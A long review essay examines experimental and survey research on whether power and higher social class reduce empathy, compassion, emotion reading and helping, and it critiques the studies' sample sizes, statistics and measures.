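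Van Kleef and colleagues preferred to explain the result by motivation. Powerful listeners were less interested in getting to know the talker. Once the researchers adjusted for this interest, the lower-power listeners no longer became more distressed or compassionate as the talker's distress rose. Talkers also felt less connected to powerful listeners. The motivational explanation is close to Rousseau's argument from need and to the theory Magee and Smith later developed.

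The students answered the questions about friendship after the conversations, so their interest in the partner may have been a result of compassion rather than its cause. Two of the statements were "I feel close to the other participant" and "I feel like the other participant and I are friends." Somebody who has just felt sorry for a stranger will probably agree with these more than somebody who hasn't. Adjusting for a result of compassion would make the original effect disappear in much the same way as adjusting for a cause.

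Van Kleef and colleagues also measured how powerful people felt rather than giving anyone power, and they acknowledge that something else about those people could explain the results. For example, students with plenty of friends may feel more influential than lonely students and also be less interested in making another friend or having a personal conversation.

Safety does not easily explain this result. Being able to get one's way with friends does not protect anyone from bereavement or their parents' divorce, so the powerful students had nearly as much reason as the others to think that these things could happen to them. But Aristotle's argument depends on what people believe, and the powerful students might still have felt safer in general, with little basis in fact. Nobody asked the listeners whether they thought the talker's misfortune could happen to them.

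### Calm listeners and uncaring ones

Listeners reported distress and compassion, but only compassion bears directly on concern. Distress at another person's suffering is partly about oneself, and one way to end it is to leave. Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Compassion* and argued that compassion is a separate emotion, with its own patterns of touch, posture and voice, and that it responds to undeserved suffering, as Aristotle thought pity did. If Van Kleef and colleagues had measured only distress, their results would have been compatible with powerful people coping well in a crisis.

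The heart measure raises the same problem. The heart speeds up slightly when a person breathes in and slows when they breathe out. Physiologists call this variation respiratory sinus arrhythmia and use its size to estimate how strongly the vagus nerve is slowing the heart. Van Kleef and colleagues compared the first two minutes of each conversation with a quiet period earlier in the session. In powerful listeners the variation grew with the talker's distress, while in the others it did not reliably change. Earlier research had found a similar increase in women who were told to control their emotions while discussing an upsetting film. Van Kleef and colleagues therefore suggested, though they called it speculative, that powerful listeners had been calming themselves to avoid feeling the other person's pain.

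Seven years later, two members of the same team helped show that an increase in this variation can mean something quite different. Stellar, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *Affective and Physiological Responses to the Suffering of Others*, measured the variation in people watching others suffer. In their first study, it was larger when 51 students watched a young woman talk about her grandfather's death than when they later watched her describe a nature documentary. In further studies, it was larger during scenes of suffering than during material meant to make people feel proud or inspired.

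In the fourth study, with 89 students, those whose variation increased more also looked and sounded more compassionate to independent coders, but not more distressed. These students also reported more compassion on a set of related words and in a continuous rating they made while rewatching the film, but not in a single rating given right after the first viewing.

The 2008 heart data therefore don't show whether a listener was shutting the talker out or was calmly concerned. Stellar and colleagues even suggest that calming one's own distress may be part of how compassion works. The compassion that powerful listeners reported did not rise with the talker's distress, which counts against calm concern, but they reported it only by rating three words. Nobody had a chance to help, so the study didn't test whether the powerful listeners would have done less for the talker.

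### Power, detail and concern

Woltin, Corneille and colleagues (2011), in *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, proposed that powerless people might care more because they think in more detail. Smith and Trope had earlier found that people primed with low power paid more attention to parts and less to wholes. Woltin and colleagues argued that empathic concern needs this attention to detail, because feeling sorry for a grieving person requires a clear picture of that person's feelings as distinct from one's own.

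Students rated their concern for others by scoring how well seven statements from a standard personality questionnaire described them, from 1 to 5. One statement was about feeling protective toward people whom others exploit. In the first experiment, 41 students looked at large letters made up of small letters, such as an H made of Fs, and searched for an L or an H. The target was always a small letter for one group, always the large letter for another, and an even mix of the two for a third. Afterward, the small-letter group scored 3.31 on concern, compared with 3.00 for the large-letter group and 3.05 for the mixed group.

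Comparison with the mixed group, which serves as a neutral baseline, suggests that attention to detail raised concern and attention to the whole did not change it. If power affects concern through style of thinking, then powerlessness raises concern above its usual level and power doesn't lower it. Woltin and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion, but they could not check it in their experiments on power itself, which had no neutral group.

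In the second experiment, 40 students drew a path through a maze for a cartoon mouse. Some led a hungry mouse to a piece of cheese, and others helped a mouse escape from a bird of prey. The second group reported more concern (4.26 against 3.88). Woltin and colleagues chose this task because trying to avoid losses seems to make people attend to detail. But the students in the second group rescued a small animal from being eaten just before they were asked whether they felt protective, which might have raised their scores without changing how they think. The task also involved danger only to the mouse, not to the student.

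In the third experiment, which tested the effect of power, 40 men filled in missing letters in words. Half the words were neutral, and the rest related to power for one group ("po_er") and to powerlessness for the other ("su_mi_sion"). After the researchers dropped four men who had guessed that the two tasks were connected, the powerless group scored 3.89 and the powerful group 3.47, an effect size (d) of about 0.8. With only 36 men left, the true effect size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.5.

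A fourth experiment repeated this with the recall prime and 41 people, mostly women. Woltin and colleagues report averages of 4.02 for low power and 3.83 for high power, and a significant difference (p = .020). But with the standard deviations they give (0.58 and 0.55), a difference of 0.19 in a sample of that size produces a p of about .29, which is far from significant. The averages, the standard deviations or the test must be wrong, and readers cannot tell which.

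Another problem is that the questionnaire is supposed to measure a lasting trait. A few minutes of filling in words can hardly change how someone has generally behaved toward people in trouble, but it might change how they describe themselves. The researchers warn that the setting in which people answer may raise or lower their scores. None of these experiments involved anyone who was suffering or required participants to do anything for someone else.

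Some of the evidence for the link between power and detailed thinking is also no longer reliable. Jens Förster was one of the paper's four authors, and the paper relies partly on an article he published alone in 2009, in which people primed with low power found it easier to list differences than similarities. The University of Amsterdam, his former employer, later hired three statisticians to examine his publications. According to Retraction Watch's *Yet another investigation casts doubt on Förster's findings, he responds with outrage* (2015), the statisticians found that in many experiments the group averages lay suspiciously close to a straight line. They placed eight papers, including the 2009 article, in the category "strong statistical evidence for low veracity." Förster has denied manipulating data.

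According to Retraction Watch's *Journal adds concern notice to paper by psychologist Jens Förster* (2017), journals retracted three of the eight papers, attached expressions of concern to three and left two unchanged. The American Psychological Association published four of the eight and retracted two of them. The 2009 article must be one of those two, because *Second Appeal to Retractions of 2 Articles Published in APA Journals* (Sokol-Chang, 2017) names the two that the association kept, and the 2009 article is not among them. The paper by Woltin and colleagues is not among the flagged papers that Retraction Watch names, and its result on power and concern could be correct even if the explanation were wrong. But a 2025 replication with 265 people, listed in FORRT's online atlas of replications under *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, found no significant difference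 between the powerful and the powerless.

The word fragments in the third experiment came from Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall, who had reported in 2009 that power made people better at working out what others think and feel. Judith Hall had also urged caution about the 2006 results.

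## 2009 to 2025: experiments in which power increased care

Hall later co-authored research in which experiments had the opposite results to those of 2006. Two papers from 2001 had already described powerful people who noticed others more, or treated them better, than people without power did.

### Attentive professors and judges

Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, doubted Fiske's view that bosses pay little attention to their staff, because most bosses need to know something about their staff to do their own jobs. They had 82 students each play a professor or a student and exchange emails for more than an hour. Those playing students could only make requests and wait for professors to grant or refuse them. The participants' four correspondents were really a computer program, which gave each one a personality and three emails. Every email contained one detail relevant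 to the request and one irrelevant detail. "Jim", for instance, had left an assignment until the last minute and had once played on the amateur golf circuit.

Afterward, participants wrote down all the details they could remember, then matched a list of details to the people who had sent them. Overbeck and Park repeated the experiment with 84 students playing judges and attorneys. They also ran a version with 86 students in which the judges had to settle administrative questions, such as when to hold family court, and the attorneys only had to know what the judges had decided.

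| Roles | Relevant details recalled (powerful vs. powerless) | d for recall | Relevant details matched to the right sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors and students | 5.76 vs. 1.59 of 12 | 1.6 | 8.48 vs. 4.68 of 12 |
| Judges and attorneys | 5.34 vs. 2.55 of 12 | 1.0 | 8.34 vs. 6.28 of 12 |
| Judges and attorneys, with administrative memos | 4.65 vs. 3.56 of 6 | 0.6 | 5.14 vs. 5.07 of 6 |

These effects are large, and the samples were bigger than in the study where 57 students drew an E on their foreheads. Even the smallest of the three effects on recall has a confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

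The design may have favored the powerful, though. Professors had to use the details in an email to decide what to do, while students read replies that had already settled the matter. To address this, Overbeck and Park had the attorneys summarize each reply and plan their next step. The gap in recall then shrank but did not disappear. Nobody's real grades or pay depended on the replies, so the students and attorneys lacked the main reason Fiske gives for studying a boss. The results show that people can pay close attention to others they don't depend on, but they are weaker evidence about how closely people watch a boss who could really fire them.

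Overbeck and Park concluded from the version with memos that duties to an organization can draw powerful people's attention away from individuals. But to save time they had also cut the number of correspondents from four to three and the emails from twelve to six, which made the matching task much easier. Judges matched 86 percent of the relevant details correctly, up from 70 percent, and attorneys 85 percent, up from 52. The judges had not become worse at the task. The attorneys had caught up, and with both groups near full marks there was little room for a gap. (On a different task, rating how alike the correspondents were, the attorneys did better than the judges, and that does fit the explanation Overbeck and Park prefer.)

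Remembering people is also very different from caring about them. One student playing a judge replied to Jim's request for a committee recommendation, "Are you sure you are responsible enough to even inquire about this position". Jim was the irresponsible character in the program, so this judge may have been paying attention.

Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, studied something closer to concern. Students who felt responsible for others' needs ("communal" people) used power to take on extra work, while students who saw relationships as exchanges ("exchange" people) used it to pass work to their partners. The researchers proposed that communal people link power with social responsibility and exchange people link it with self-interest, so the same reminder of power would bring out different goals. They gave the reminders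 unobtrusively, through words in one study and cues in the surroundings in two others.

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned reminders of power, but they couldn't randomly assign whether a student was communal or exchange-oriented, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they want to look fair. Still, if power simply reduced concern, it should have made both groups less generous.

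### Reading other people more accurately

Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall's *Give a person power and he or she will show interpersonal sensitivity* (2009) directly contradicted the 2006 results on accuracy. They used "interpersonal sensitivity" to mean judging other people correctly, which includes empathic accuracy but is somewhat broader, and measured it differently in each of four studies.

In the first study, 76 people interacted in high-power or low-power positions. In the second, 134 people saw words related to high power, to low power or to neither. In the third, 96 people did the recall prime or a neutral version of it. The people with high power consistently judged others more accurately than the people with low power. In the fourth study, of 157 people, those who identified with an empathic leadership style judged others better than those who identified with an egoistic one.

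The recall prime had produced opposite results in two sets of experiments, neither of them large. If the 76 people in the first study were split evenly, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if d was about 0.65 or more. Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2013), in *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy*, cite an early meta-analysis that put the average advantage of the powerful at r = .07, or a d of about 0.14. With a true effect that small, a study of 76 people would get a significant result in the right direction about one time in eleven, and an 80 percent chance would require about 1,600 people. So either the effects in these experiments were much larger than average, or luck and selective publication helped produce the published results. The same is true of the 2006 experiments, which needed an effect at least as large in the other direction.

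When studies on either side of the argument compare high with low power, it is also unclear which group changed. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, in *Low power individuals in social power research*, found that many studies of power lack the control groups needed to tell, and that researchers mostly credit the effects to high power anyway.

Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall found that feeling respected and proud partly explained why powerful people read others better. Being in charge may have helped partly by making them feel respected, in which case a despised prison guard might not show the same improvement.

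Researchers have suggested several ways to reconcile the opposite findings on accuracy. Bombari and colleagues point out that scores on different tests of accuracy are only weakly related, if at all. Someone who is good at naming the emotion in a photograph may be poor at working out what a person in a video is thinking, and power could affect the two skills differently. They also list a 2006 experiment by Hall and others in which powerful people read their subordinates less well because the subordinates sent more ambiguous signals.

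In *Toward a better understanding of the interpersonal effects of power*, Pril (2017) used reaction times to measure basic attention to others, and concluded that power reduces sensitivity only to people outside the power relationship. This would explain why Overbeck and Park's professors kept track of their students, while Galinsky's powerful students overlooked an absent friend who had nothing to do with the power they had recalled. It explains the second and third studies of Schmid Mast and colleagues less well, because participants who read a few words about power were not in charge of the people they then judged.

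### People already disposed to help

In *Social Power Facilitates the Effect of Prosocial Orientation on Empathic Accuracy*, Côté, Kraus and colleagues (2011) asked whether power affects empathic accuracy differently in different people. They used "prosocial orientation" to mean, roughly, an inclination to care about and help others. In all three studies, the link between this inclination and greater empathic accuracy was stronger among powerful people than among those with less power.

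In one study of face-to-face conversations, researchers treated respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the variation in heart rate with breathing, as a sign of prosocial orientation. Keltner co-wrote both this study and the 2008 paper in which he and his colleagues interpreted a rise in the same measure as a sign of shutting out someone else's pain. Both interpretations could be right, since a person's usual level of variation may mean something different from a rise during a sad story, but the measure is too ambiguous for this study to be strong evidence on its own.

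A second study was an experiment in which Côté and colleagues put some people in a prosocial frame of mind and made some feel powerful. The prosocial frame of mind improved people's ability to judge a stranger's emotions, but only if they felt powerful. This is the best evidence of the three because the researchers created both the frame of mind and the feeling of power, instead of relying on existing differences between people.

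In the third study, of employees, a prosocial disposition was more closely related to accuracy among those in high positions. This study is weaker evidence because, as Hall pointed out, people do not get real positions at random. A firm that promotes kind people only if they are also perceptive would produce the same pattern even if promotion did not change anyone.

Power could strengthen the link between kindness and accuracy by improving accuracy in kind people, worsening it in unkind people, or both. These results therefore don't quite establish that power makes kind people more perceptive. Bombari and colleagues list the second study as showing no significant overall effect of power, which would fit gains among people in the prosocial frame of mind that roughly canceled losses among the others.

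Testing claims of this type also takes more participants than testing simple comparisons. To show that power affects kind people differently from unkind ones, researchers have to estimate the effect of power in each half of the sample and compare the two estimates. The margin of error on that comparison is twice as large as on the overall effect of power in the same sample, so it takes about four times as many people to reach the same precision. This problem also affects Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh's results and the 2008 study of compassion.

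### Power and helping in 2025

Judging a person's feelings correctly is useful to a nurse, but also to a con artist. Two papers from 2025 measured helping instead.

*Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025), in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, compared how power and status affect helping. The researchers sensibly looked only at help that could not raise the helper's own status, since people often give generously to win admiration, and researchers who counted such gifts could mistake ambition for kindness. People with elevated power helped more than people with elevated status, which goes against the common view that respect makes people considerate and power makes them selfish. But this does not by itself show that power raises helping above its ordinary level, because the difference could also arise if status lowered it.

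Cai and Yang (2025), in *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality*, proposed that power makes people more grateful and that grateful people help more. Among 193 people in their first study, those who felt more powerful were more willing to help, whether or not they were returning a favor, and gratitude statistically accounted for part of the link. In their second study, they gave some of 199 people power and others none. Those with power felt more grateful, and people who felt more grateful tended to help more in return for a favor.

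The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the questionnaire study. It reported that power increased reciprocal helping, but a person who repays favors may do nothing for a stranger who has none to offer. The experiment also compared having power with lacking it, so the difference may have arisen because powerlessness made people ungrateful. With about 100 people in each group, it could reliably detect an effect of about 0.4 or more, which is better than most of the earlier experiments, but it could still miss small effects.

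### Does power free people to do what they already want?

Many psychologists explain these mixed results by saying that power frees people to act on the goals they already have. *Power as Active Self* presents a version of this view, in which power magnifies whatever part of a person's self-knowledge is active. That can include lasting dispositions, passing emotions and cues from the surroundings. The view is compatible with the approach theory, but it does not assume that uninhibited people will be selfish.

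The difference from a general loss of empathy is easier to see with a simple formula. Let g stand for a person's goals, from −1 for someone who wants only their own advantage to +1 for someone who mainly wants to help. Suppose that gaining power changes how much the person cares about others by

a + m × g

where a is the effect that power has on everybody and m is how strongly it magnifies existing goals. If power causes a general loss of empathy, a is negative and m is zero, so saints and crooks lose equal amounts. If it only magnifies goals, a is zero and m is positive, so saints improve and crooks get worse. In that case two laboratories could get opposite averages just because one recruited kinder students or gave them a task that called for more kindness.

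Both could also be true. If a is −0.2 and m is 0.4, power reduces care in people whose g is below 0.5 and increases it in those above. A researcher who tested only very helpful people would then correctly conclude that power makes them more caring, even though it makes most people less caring.

The results of Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh and of Côté and colleagues are good evidence that m is positive, at least for sharing out work and for empathic accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about a. Overbeck and Park's results and those of Schmid Mast and colleagues make a general loss of attention and accuracy unlikely. A general loss of compassion is harder to rule out because, unlike the 2008 study, none of these experiments had people listen to a stranger describe their suffering.

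The face-reading experiment of 2006 does not fit the magnifying view well. If power helps people pursue whatever goal they have, those who recalled having power should have made fewer errors than the neutral group, but they made more. A defender could reply, perhaps correctly, that the students did not really want to do well on 24 photographs. But if researchers can decide what people wanted after seeing the results, no result could count against the view. The view can be tested only if someone measures or creates the goals beforehand, as Côté and colleagues did.

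It is also unclear whether the goals that matter are ones people already have or ones their situation gives them. Galinsky, Magee and colleagues argued in 2008 that powerful people are less influenced by their situation, so their own inclinations matter more. They acknowledged that this seems inconsistent with Overbeck and Park's results. The students in that study presumably did not arrive wanting to keep track of Jim's assignments. They adopted that goal because it came with the role of professor.

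Annika Scholl and colleagues proposed that this could happen when focusing on another person leads people to think of power as a responsibility. Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese, in *Power and Social Information Processing*, similarly emphasize how people understand the power they have. If they are right, a hospital could make its managers more considerate by changing what it tells them the job is for.

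Even so, power may change what people want as well as how freely they act on it. If feeling powerful made some listeners in the 2008 study less interested in getting to know the talker, the magnifying view leaves out an important part of the process. Cai and Yang's explanation also goes beyond that view, because in it power creates gratitude rather than releasing gratitude people already felt.

Overbeck and Park's judges had nothing to fear from the attorneys but still paid attention to them. Overbeck and Park also mention a 1982 study by Ng with a result closer to Rousseau's claim about the French and the Turks. People dividing rewards usually favor their own group, but when Ng made powerful participants' power less secure, they favored the other group. They may have felt for the other group, as Rousseau would expect, or they may have been trying to win goodwill from people who could soon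 be in charge.

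## 2010 to 2026: social class, felt rank and concern for others

Around 2010, Keltner and several colleagues began comparing people of different social classes. Writing about being in charge may make a student feel powerful for a few minutes, but someone who grew up rich has had advantages for decades, so class seems a good way to test whether advantage makes people care less about others. They reasoned that a parent who can't afford daycare has to rely on neighbors and relatives, which gives the parent more reason to notice how those people feel. Fiske had made much the same argument about employees and their bosses.

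Some of the research that followed compared motor resonance or brain responses to pain, but most of it used behavior, tests and questionnaires.

### The first studies

Kraus, Côté and Keltner (2010) reported three studies in *Social Class, Contextualism, and Empathic Accuracy*, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Upper-Class People Have Trouble Recognizing Others' Emotions*. In the first, university employees with more education were worse at naming the emotions in photographs of faces. In the second, students who ranked their families higher in social class were worse at judging a stranger's emotions during a group job interview.

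In the third study, the researchers tried to change people's sense of their own rank. Students looked at a picture of a ladder representing American society and compared themselves with people at the very top or the very bottom. Those who compared themselves with the top, and so presumably felt lower, did better at the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, which shows 36 photographs of eyes, each with four words to choose from. Kraus boldly concluded that with a temporary change of context "social class differences in any number of behaviors can be eliminated."

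In *Class and compassion* (2012), Stellar, Manzo and colleagues found that less affluent people agreed more with statements such as "I often notice people who need help." Common Dreams (2012) reports that this held after the researchers adjusted for gender, ethnicity and spiritual beliefs. In another study, people competed in job interviews for a cash prize. According to Pro Bono Australia (2012), lower-class interviewees saw more stress, anxiety and embarrassment in their rivals and felt more compassion for them. Stellar thought the upper-class interviewees cared but were worse at noticing distress, the opposite of what Van Kleef and colleagues had concluded about powerful listeners in 2008.

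People who see more distress in a rival don't necessarily read the rival more accurately, though. Stellar and colleagues note that lower-class people tend to have more negative emotions, so some interviewees may have assumed that their rivals felt as nervous as they did.

In *Having less, giving more* (2010), Paul Piff and colleagues found that lower-class people gave more points to a stranger in a dictator game, in which one player decides how much to hand over. They also thought people should give a larger share of their salaries to charity, gave more points to a partner in a game of trust, and were more willing to give up time for a lab partner who arrived late. In 2012 Piff and colleagues published seven more studies, in which higher-class people drove less considerately, lied more in negotiations and took more from others. In one study, participants who first thought about how much better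 off they were than other people took more candy from a supply that would otherwise go to children.

These were small studies. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, give sample sizes of roughly 80 to 155 for the 2010 paper and 90 to 274 for the 2012 one. They also report a calculation by the psychologist Gregory Francis, who estimated that even if the effects were real, the chance of all seven 2012 studies getting significant results was only .02. That is about what it would be if each study had a 57 percent chance. Seven successes out of seven therefore suggests that some failures went unreported, or that the researchers had some freedom to choose which analyses to report. The effect may still be real, but the seven successes are weaker evidence for it than they look.

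Guinote and colleagues, whose work Korndörfer and colleagues also describe, took a more direct approach by telling students that their department or art school had high or low prestige, whether or not it was true. Students who believed it had low prestige picked up more pens when the experimenter dropped some. The experiment tested status rather than class or power, and its result would fit the 2025 finding that people with elevated status help less than people with elevated power. But their four studies had only about 44 to 82 participants each.

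### Reading emotions

Deveney, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How generalizable is the inverse relationship between social class and emotion perception?*, first repeated the ladder experiment online with 179 American adults. Comparing themselves with the top or bottom of society changed neither people's scores on the eyes test nor how they ranked themselves. Those who had compared themselves with the top put themselves at 4.83 on the ten-rung ladder, and those who had compared themselves with the bottom put themselves at 4.66, so any difference was the opposite of the one intended. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether feeling lower improves empathic accuracy, but it casts doubt on how easily a few minutes of writing can change a person's sense of class.

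Regardless of the writing task, people who ranked themselves higher did slightly worse on the eyes test. Deveney and colleagues then analyzed much larger online samples that included income and education but no self-ranking, and the negative link disappeared.

| Research | People | Measure of class | Test | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deveney and colleagues | 179 | Ladder | Eyes | −.15 |
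| Deveney and colleagues | 2,726 | Own education | Eyes | .02 |
| Deveney and colleagues | 4,225 | Parents' education | Eyes | .06 |
| Deveney and colleagues | 2,564 | Own education | Naming basic emotions | .05 |
| Deveney and colleagues | 2,079 | Own education | Telling expressions apart | .09 |
| Dietze and Knowles | about 750 | Self-described class | Eyes | −.17 |

(The links are correlations or standardized regression coefficients, which are close enough for a rough comparison.)

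Education might raise scores on the eyes test because the answers include difficult words. In the first sample, each extra point on a vocabulary test was associated with about two thirds of a point more on the eyes test. A college graduate could be worse at reading eyes and still score well by knowing the words. But the positive link was largest for telling expressions apart, a task that presumably depends less on vocabulary.

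Dietze and Knowles (2021) asked people which class they belonged to, from poor to upper class. Those who placed themselves higher did worse on the eyes test and on a test of perspective-taking. The link with emotion reading returned in a preregistered repeat with 418 young Americans, on both the eyes test and a set of short silent films of faces. (Researchers who preregister a study publish their predictions and planned analyses before collecting or examining the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterward.)

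The link in that replication came entirely from the men, though. On the eyes test it was −.26 for men and .03 for women, and a preregistered check of Dietze and Knowles's own data gave −.39 and −.07. Perhaps women remain more dependent on others even when they are well off, and so still have reasons to pay attention to them. That would fit the argument from dependence, but nobody measured how dependent these women were.

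### Two opposed results in May 2025

In *Higher self-assessed subjective social status is associated with worse perception*, Lee, Khaw and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered study of 1,197 people. To avoid rewarding a large vocabulary, they used one- to five-second videos of an actor speaking meaningless syllables. Viewers chose the actor's emotion from a list of 14 common ones and earned money for correct answers.

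Participants answered correctly for about 60 percent of the videos. Those who placed themselves higher on the ladder did slightly worse (r = −.06). After adjustment for age, gender, ethnicity, politics, agreeableness and felt power, each extra rung was associated with accuracy 0.45 percentage points lower. Someone on the eighth rung would therefore make about 2.7 more mistakes per hundred videos than someone on the second. Two other measures of subjective social status were not reliably linked to accuracy.

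Results also differed between the objective measures. People with higher personal incomes did slightly worse, but after the same adjustments, people with more education did better. So the pattern suggested by Deveney's results, with negative links for subjective measures and positive links for objective ones, does not always hold.

In the same month, Kafetsios, Hess and colleagues (2025) reported the reverse in *Higher social class is associated with higher contextualized emotion recognition accuracy*. They tested 338 people in the Czech Republic and then people in 12 cultural groups across Europe, North America and Asia. Those who ranked themselves higher recognized emotions more accurately. Kafetsios and colleagues argue that tests with a single face turn social perception into a matching puzzle. In their own test, viewers judge the emotion of one person shown in a group. They receive one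 score for recognizing the emotion that person is meant to show and another for how much they see emotions that aren't meant to be there.

The test does seem to matter. When the same Czech volunteers took a standard test with single faces, their ladder ranking had no reliable link with their scores. Only the test had changed, so it must account for the difference. But a correlation from 338 people has a margin of error of about ±.11, so the standard test could easily have missed a link as small as Lee's −.06. The sample was also 71 percent women, so it should show very little of the negative link if that link exists only in men.

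The explanation for the positive link is less well supported. Kafetsios and colleagues suggest that higher-class people think of themselves as more independent, focus on the central person and are less distracted by the surrounding faces. If so, people may score well on their test of sensitivity to social context partly by ignoring the other faces. The largest study of the question, *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025), found no such focus. When people rated emotional faces, contextual information influenced higher-class people more in the United States, France and India, and there was no reliable difference in Switzerland.

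The choice of test and the choice of class measure probably each explain part of the conflict. Neither explains all of it, since Lee and Kafetsios used the same ladder, and Deveney found links in both directions with the same eyes test. The links are also so small that a modest bias in either test could reverse them, and knowing a person's class barely helps predict how well that person reads faces.

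### Compassion in four countries

Empathic accuracy is only indirectly relevant to the old argument about kings. Batruch and colleagues also examined compassion, as part of a project that tested 35 published claims about class on 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. They preregistered the analyses and sent their plans to the original researchers for comment. About half the claims held up, including most of those about control, self-esteem and entitlement, but most of those about caring for others did not.

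An earlier study of 1,519 Americans found that people with lower incomes felt more compassion. Batruch and colleagues found the same pattern in the United States, but the link was tiny (−.03), and they found no reliable link in the other three countries they studied. When they combined the data from all four countries, higher-class people reported more compassion by eight of the nine measures of class they tried.

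That result doesn't show that the rich are compassionate. People from higher classes also reported more contentment, pride and, generally, love, so they may just report more pleasant feelings in general. Compassion is one of these feelings on the questionnaire, and a person who describes herself as compassionate may still be unmoved by a stranger's story about a dying friend. The 2008 study had people listen to such stories, but no study as large as the questionnaire study has used them to compare social classes.

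Batruch and colleagues also asked whether people thought their society was fair. The positive link between class and compassion was stronger among those who did. Among those who doubted it, higher-class people reported less compassion on some measures. One might expect the opposite, since believing that everyone gets what they deserve could make the rich feel less for the poor, much as Rousseau's rich comfort themselves by supposing the poor too stupid to suffer. The result was one of 621 such comparisons, so it needs a separate test.

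### Who helps

Outside psychology, researchers had long found that richer people give and volunteer more. Korndörfer and colleagues therefore looked at large surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries, with 1,421 to 37,136 people in each analysis. Higher-class people were more likely to donate and to volunteer, gave a larger share of their household income, reported helping others more in everyday life, and were more trusting and trustworthy in a game with a stranger. Some links varied by country or by measure of class, but the negative effect of higher class did not appear under any condition.

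This seems to contradict the well-known claim that poor people give away a larger share of their income than rich people do, but that claim often comes from figures that cover only donors. In one American survey, donors in lower-income households gave 4.3 percent of their income, and donors in the highest-income households gave 2.1 percent. But poor households are less likely to give anything. As a hypothetical example, if 20 percent of the poor households and 70 percent of the rich ones gave, the average across all households would be 0.86 percent of income for the poor and 1.47 percent for the rich.

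The percentage of income people donate isn't enough to show who is more generous, since 1 percent of a small income may be a week's grocery money. Donation surveys also count gifts to the donor's own church or old university, which may have little to do with concern for people in trouble.

Games avoid some of these problems, but they have not consistently supported Piff's results. According to *Does economic inequality moderate the effect of class on prosocial behavior?*, hospital doctors gave more to anonymous strangers than nurses did, and German ninth-graders at better schools gave more in the dictator game than those at worse ones. In two preregistered studies, Stamos and colleagues (2020) repeated the 2010 research on giving and found no significant effect.

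In one of the seven 2012 studies, 108 people said whether they would deceive someone in an imagined negotiation. Batruch and colleagues repeated it with thousands of participants per country. They found that higher-class people were slightly less willing to deceive in the United States and France (−.03 in each) and somewhat less willing in India (−.12). They found no reliable difference in Switzerland. They also tested a 2015 claim that higher-class people cheat for themselves while lower-class people cheat to help others, and found no sign of it in any country.

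*Social class and prosociality* (2025), by Junhui Wu and colleagues, pooled 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies. Higher-class people were slightly more helpful, with a correlation of .065 (confidence interval .055 to .075). If class and helpfulness both followed bell curves, someone in the upper half by class would have about a 52 percent chance of being in the more helpful half. The correlation was nearly the same for subjective (.063) and objective (.066) measures of class.

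Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that richer people help more because helping takes resources and they have more to spare. The link was stronger for actual helping (.079) than for intentions to help (.039), as one would expect if people of all classes wanted to help about equally and differed mainly in what they could spare. If this is right, the meta-analysis is weak evidence about concern, because someone who gives nothing for lack of means may still care a great deal.

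The correlation between social class and helping was .065 when other people could see the help and .016 when they could not. Richer participants may have helped to gain a good reputation. But Wu (2025) notes in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, an article for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that only a few studies addressed this question. Batruch and colleagues tested it directly by having people donate raffle-style tickets in public or in private, and found that the effect of the setting did not reliably differ by class.

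### Helping face to face and helping with money

The results in Wu's collection averaged .065, but they varied far more than chance would explain. Q, a standard measure of spread, was 35,947, compared with the roughly 1,105 expected from chance alone. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, tried to explain the differences. They argue that working-class people are more used to depending on others, so they respond more strongly to a person in front of them, but that they have less money to give. If they are right, the effect of class should depend on the kind of help being measured.

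| | Costs no money | Costs money |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Working-class people help more (sitting with a worried neighbor) | The two influences oppose each other (lending the neighbor cash) |
| At a distance | Little difference (passing on an appeal) | Richer people help more (giving to a charity) |

Stark and colleagues reanalyzed the 245 studies in Wu's collection that measured actual behavior, which covered 679,721 people. The link between class and helping varied with whether the help was given face to face and whether it cost money, which fits their argument. They then used survey data to examine the two proposed causes, and ran a preregistered experiment with 958 people that varied how much participants had to give and whether they depended on the person who needed help.

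This account is better than either side's earlier one because it explains how laboratory studies of helping a flustered partner and surveys about donations could both be right. It still doesn't explain some of the first studies. In the dictator game that Piff used in 2010, people gave points to a stranger, which is closer to the lower right-hand corner of the table, where richer people should give more.

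Dependence also makes helping hard to interpret. Someone who fixes a neighbor's sink when he needs the neighbor to mind his children on Friday may be fond of the neighbor, or may only be acting out of self-interest. Stark's experiment has the same difficulty, since anyone who depends on another person has a selfish reason to keep that person happy. Magee and Smith would expect real closeness to grow out of such arrangements, and it may, but researchers can't distinguish closeness from self-interest by counting favors.

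### Does advantage cause the difference?

Researchers can't randomly assign people to be rich, so nearly all of these results are correlations and have the same weakness as comparisons between managers and their staff.

Lee and colleagues tried to find out whether rank affects skill at reading emotions or skill affects rank. People who have risen since childhood should be good at reading emotions if the skill helps people get ahead, and bad at it if rising makes people less attentive. About 40 percent of participants said they had risen on the ladder, and nearly as many said they had fallen. Those who reported rising did slightly worse on the videos.

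Lee and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak even by that standard. The result would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three measures of status. People who have risen also tend to rank higher now, and once the researchers accounted for current rank, the change in rank explained nothing more. Participants were also recalling their childhood rank, perhaps decades later.

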